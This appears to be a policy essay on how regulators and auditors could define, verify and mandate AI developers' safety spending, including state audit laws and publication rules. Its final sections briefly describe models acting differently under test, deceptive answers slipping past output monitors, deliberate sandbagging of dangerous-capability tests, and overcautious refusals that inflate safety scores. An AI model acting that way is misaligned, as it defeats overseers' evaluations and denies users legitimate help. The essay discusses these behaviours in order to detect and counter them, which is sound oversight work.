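### Separating safety from capability

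Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research by goals that are "empirically separable" from general gains in capability. They point out that in ordinary computing, people can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one, but in AI, safety and capability are much more intertwined.

To apply this to the post-training budget, an auditor could have the developer train two copies of a model, one with the refusal data and one without. If the data raised refusals of dangerous requests from 80 to 95 percent and left math and coding scores unchanged, the refusal work would pass. Work that mainly raised users' ratings would probably fail, since scores on a preference test like MT-Bench correlate closely with capability.

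The separability test has a serious defect. Spending on moderators and compliance lawyers would pass easily, because work such as banning scammers doesn't make a model more capable. A regulator would therefore have to combine the test with another rule, such as counting only research.

The test is also expensive because each comparison needs an extra training run. An auditor could therefore use it only on a sample of projects. The developer might also pick safety tests that correlate only weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which would make such a choice easier to spot.

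| Definition | Moderators ($300 million) | Compliance team ($150 million) | Mixed post-training ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed tax credit's list | Mostly excluded | Partly included | Included |
| Main purpose is reducing severe risk | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Depends on the evidence of purpose |
| Wouldn't happen otherwise | Excluded | Excluded | Mostly excluded |
| Separable from capability | Included | Included | Refusals included, most of the rest excluded |

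An accountant could apply the tax credit's list, but the list includes the largest doubtful item. The definitions that might exclude that item require someone to weigh evidence about motives, imagine a different company, or run experiments.

### What an auditor can certify

Auditors offer two levels of assurance about a reported figure. Reasonable assurance means the auditor has gathered enough evidence to support the figure. Limited assurance is cheaper, but the auditor checks less and says only that nothing seemed wrong.

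An auditor can confirm that a developer spent the money by checking payroll and chip bills. She can also confirm that the developer followed a written rule, as long as the rule depends on facts in the company's records. If the rule excludes moderators, she can check job descriptions and where the company booked their pay. If it counts lawyers only when they work on catastrophic risk, she can ask for timesheets.

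For post-training, those methods would establish that the developer spent $500 million and classified it the same way as last year, but not that the work was mainly for safety or made the model safer. Cooley (2026), a law firm's guide to the new audits in Illinois, similarly distinguishes AI audits from the financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits that companies already know, because an AI audit requires judgments about how safe a model is and whether the measures against its risks work.

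A purely financial check would still be useful because it would catch invented spending and force the developer to write down a definition and keep to it. But readers may take a clean audit opinion to mean more than it does. An auditor could correctly certify that 14 percent of a developer's spending went to safety under the developer's own definition, even if only 2 percent went to core risk research.

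Auditors also disregard errors they consider too small to matter. If the auditor set the limit for such errors at 1 percent of total spending, the example developer could misclassify up to $100 million, half of its core risk research budget. The limit would have to be based on safety spending instead.

### Illinois and California

Two states have recently passed laws on AI audits, and those audits might be able to cover a spending figure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the stronger requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

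These rules are sensible, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year. The experts could also be hard to find. Many of the people who understand post-training best have worked for a frontier developer, and some may still own its shares. The law deals with this by making the auditor list everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

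The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Those restrictions would slow an auditor trying to trace $500 million through thousands of training jobs.

Outside reviewers have had much less access than this. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation organization METR, describes METR's study of the risk of companies losing control of their models. METR could only ask the companies questions with an obvious connection to that risk, so it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. A friend of the author compared it to checking a building's security without blueprints, by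 asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. A spending auditor who could only ask which jobs were for safety would face much the same limits.

As written, the Illinois audit covers the section of the law on risk frameworks, which contains no spending figure. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if one promised in its framework to devote 10 percent of its compute to safety research, the auditor would have to check whether it did. But no developer has to make that promise, and the prospect of an audit gives developers a reason not to make it.

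The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". An auditor could reasonably ask how large a budget those staff have, but the developer could just as reasonably object.

The Illinois General Assembly also banned materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it counted all its moderators in the spending it publicly claimed was against catastrophic risk. If it counted its post-training, it would have a decent chance of qualifying for the exception. According to DLA Piper, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat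 violations, which is small compared with a $500 million entry. The state also has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, so a developer that convinced itself its budget categories were trade secrets could redact them and leave officials with little more than the total.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has to consider the organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Developers don't have to hire any of these organizations or auditors, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted SB 813, calls the framework voluntary.

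Illinois requires an audit, but there is no spending figure for the auditor to check. Developers in California will have approved auditors available but won't have to use them. The California law could still be useful for a spending rule because it defines an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. If the legislature passed Senator Becker's proposal, that definition would presumably cover the records behind a developer's safety share. The California agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups would be well qualified to define safety spending, although the competitors might agree on a generous definition.

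### Publishing the work

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid most of these judgments. A developer would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results. It could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would check that the developer had published the work, without having to decide whether each project was really about safety.

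Requiring labs to publish the research they count as safety is meant to discourage relabeling, because a lab has little reason to do capability research if its rivals get the benefit. Suppose a new training method is worth $30 million to a lab that keeps it secret, but only $5 million once competitors have it too. If the lab relabeled this research as safety and had to publish it, it would lose $25 million. In the earlier model, publication makes relabeling expensive exactly when the relabeled work is valuable.

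A publication requirement does less to direct new work toward safety. The lab has to spend the compute on something it will publish, so the cost of the compute no longer affects its choice. If the best safety project is worth $1 million to the lab and a training method is still worth $5 million after publication, the lab will prefer the training method. Publication removes this preference only if the method is valuable solely because it puts the lab ahead of rivals.

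The rule works fairly well for the three teams. Moderators and compliance lawyers use little compute, so they hardly affect the figure. Automated moderation does use compute, but running it isn't research, and publishing its code would help scammers get around it. The developer could count its post-training only by giving competitors much of what makes its product good, so it would probably choose to leave most of that work out of the figure.

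The AI Futures Project worries that publication could make the research less relevant. To find out whether its newest model deceives people, a lab may need to experiment with that model's training code. If it had to publish that code, it might study an older model instead, and the findings might not apply to the new one.

The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure any progress in capabilities was disclosed. Each exception gives the lab some room to game the rules. The lab could tune a training method to its own architecture, keep the architecture secret, and publish results that no competitor could use.

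The minimum would start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough that little harm would result even if labs used it all for capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to improve safety without advancing capabilities much, and would then raise the minimum toward 25 percent. Anthropic's own labels imply that it already uses about 4 percent of its compute for safety research, so the starting level might require little change beyond publishing the work. A 25 percent minimum would be roughly a sixfold increase in that share.

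Publication would also let competitors check one another. Planned Obsolescence argues that researchers at rival companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to notice when someone violates the spirit of a rule. It is describing a more radical system, in which outsiders can see nearly all AI research, and it admits that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets. Rivals would see much less under a rule limited to safety research. They might also keep quiet about a trick they were using themselves.

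The proposed tax credit also requires developers to publish, but only their findings. A developer could publish a short paper on its post-training, keep the data and code private, and claim the credit. Haykel says publication would help outsiders assess whether the credit was producing meaningful research, and leaves the publication standards to the officials who run the credit.

The AI Futures Project considers letting labs keep their safety research private, subject to audits, a competitive alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the research was for safety and estimate how much each lab would gain by using any capability insights from it in its main models. The government would then adjust the minimum according to those gains.

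This would let researchers use the newest models and would suit dual-use work better than a yes-or-no classification. An auditor could accept that the post-training improves refusals and also estimate how much it benefits the product. Gan's results give the idea some support, since ignorance about such side benefits made a fixed compute share inefficient. But the auditor would have to forecast how useful an insight would be in a model that doesn't exist yet, largely from information the company supplies. The AI Futures Project itself prefers publication, because it doubts that regulators can make such fine distinctions.

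### Itemized figures instead of one ratio

A regulator could also leave safety spending undefined and require developers to publish what they spend in each category. The example developer would report five separate amounts. A reader worried about losing control of AI could count only core risk research, while one who also cared about fraud could add trust and safety. Readers wouldn't need to agree on a definition, and the developer couldn't choose one for them.

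The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants frontier developers to publish a breakdown of their compute by category, including pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, research that isn't training, and serving customers. These categories describe what the chips are doing, so an auditor could largely confirm the breakdown from records of computing jobs. None of the categories is called safety, so a developer would gain less by reporting work under the wrong one.

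For the same reason, this breakdown wouldn't show how much safety research a lab does. An experiment on deception might involve a small training run, whose compute would be counted with all other post-training. Readers would need a separate safety entry within each category, which would bring back some of the argument over definitions.

The best argument for a single ratio is that people will use it. A job applicant can compare 4 percent with 9 percent but may not read two tables of accounts. A minimum spending requirement also needs a single number. If developers published itemized figures instead, journalists would probably calculate a ratio themselves, but they would at least have to say what they had included.

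Developers could game the items by merging two of them, moving costs into "other", or changing the categories every year. A consistency rule like the one for the American research credit would deal with much of this, and would help readers spot relabeling the way the study of Chinese companies did.

The Institute for Progress doesn't want the law to require this breakdown. It would limit legal mandates to information about managing risk, and it relies on employees and industry bodies to persuade companies to publish the rest. It also argues that commercial secrecy is a manageable problem, because the leading labs probably already know most of the industry's general technical facts. But it acknowledges that companies now disclose the vast majority of such information in a limited way or not at all. Without a legal requirement, a developer with an embarrassing figure could continue to withhold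 it.

### Judging risk instead of spending

Some people would rather regulate developers by how dangerous they are than by how much they spend on safety. The AI Futures Project thinks this is probably the ideal form of regulation, if it could be done well. Several outside assessors would work inside each company, with the same access as an employee, and estimate the risk it would create over the coming period. The government would average their estimates and enforce a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

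A developer would gain nothing by relabeling under this rule. Its moderators, lawyers and post-training staff would matter only if their work lowered the risk, however the developer classified them. The developer would also get credit for precautions that hardly appear in a safety budget, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaved or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow.

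The weakness is that nobody can check the estimates. An assessor who put the monthly risk at 1 percent when it was really 3 percent would most likely still see an uneventful month. The AI Futures Project also observes that its limit is enormously high by the standards of aviation. If three companies each stayed at 1 percent a month for 18 months, and their risks were independent, they would together create about a 42 percent risk.

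The choice of assessors could therefore decide the result. If three of them estimate the monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent, the average is about 2.1 percent and the company is over the limit. If the most pessimistic assessor is replaced by one who estimates 1 percent, the average falls to about 0.7 percent. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe. It also fears that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove they were biased. An official who cheated on a compute share would be easier to catch.

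### Judging safety results

A regulator could instead rely on test results, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Outsiders often can't check these results, although they look more objective than risk estimates. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) say that developers withhold the material needed to verify their most important claims. A company might report that its model refused 94 percent of harmful prompts without releasing the prompts, the instructions for scoring the answers or its reason for choosing the passing mark.

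The post-training team could raise that percentage without making the model much safer. It could make the model refuse so readily that it even turned away chemistry students, which a regulator could catch by also measuring how often the model answers harmless questions. Or it could train the model on questions similar to those on the test, which is harder to catch if the developer wrote the test.

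A model's behavior can also distort its test results. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite findings that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. They also cite an experiment in which every monitor that judged models by their output missed their deceptive answers. A developer could cause such problems deliberately, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

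Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort safety claims by how much outsiders can check. Authors would normally release everything needed to repeat a test. If that would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel instead. If neither was possible, they could still describe the result but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

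Authors might exaggerate how sensitive their material was to avoid releasing it, so reviewers would check the choice and the panel could overrule it. The proposal covers conference papers, and developers can publish their claims elsewhere. But a regulator could apply the same principle and give a developer no credit for a result that no outsider could examine.

Even accurate results would measure little of the research into dangers that today's models don't yet pose. A lab might spend five years learning to control much more capable systems without improving any test score. The AI Futures Project makes a similar criticism of its own risk limit, which would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not encourage enough long-term research. A spending figure could show that research if the definition didn't combine it with post-training.
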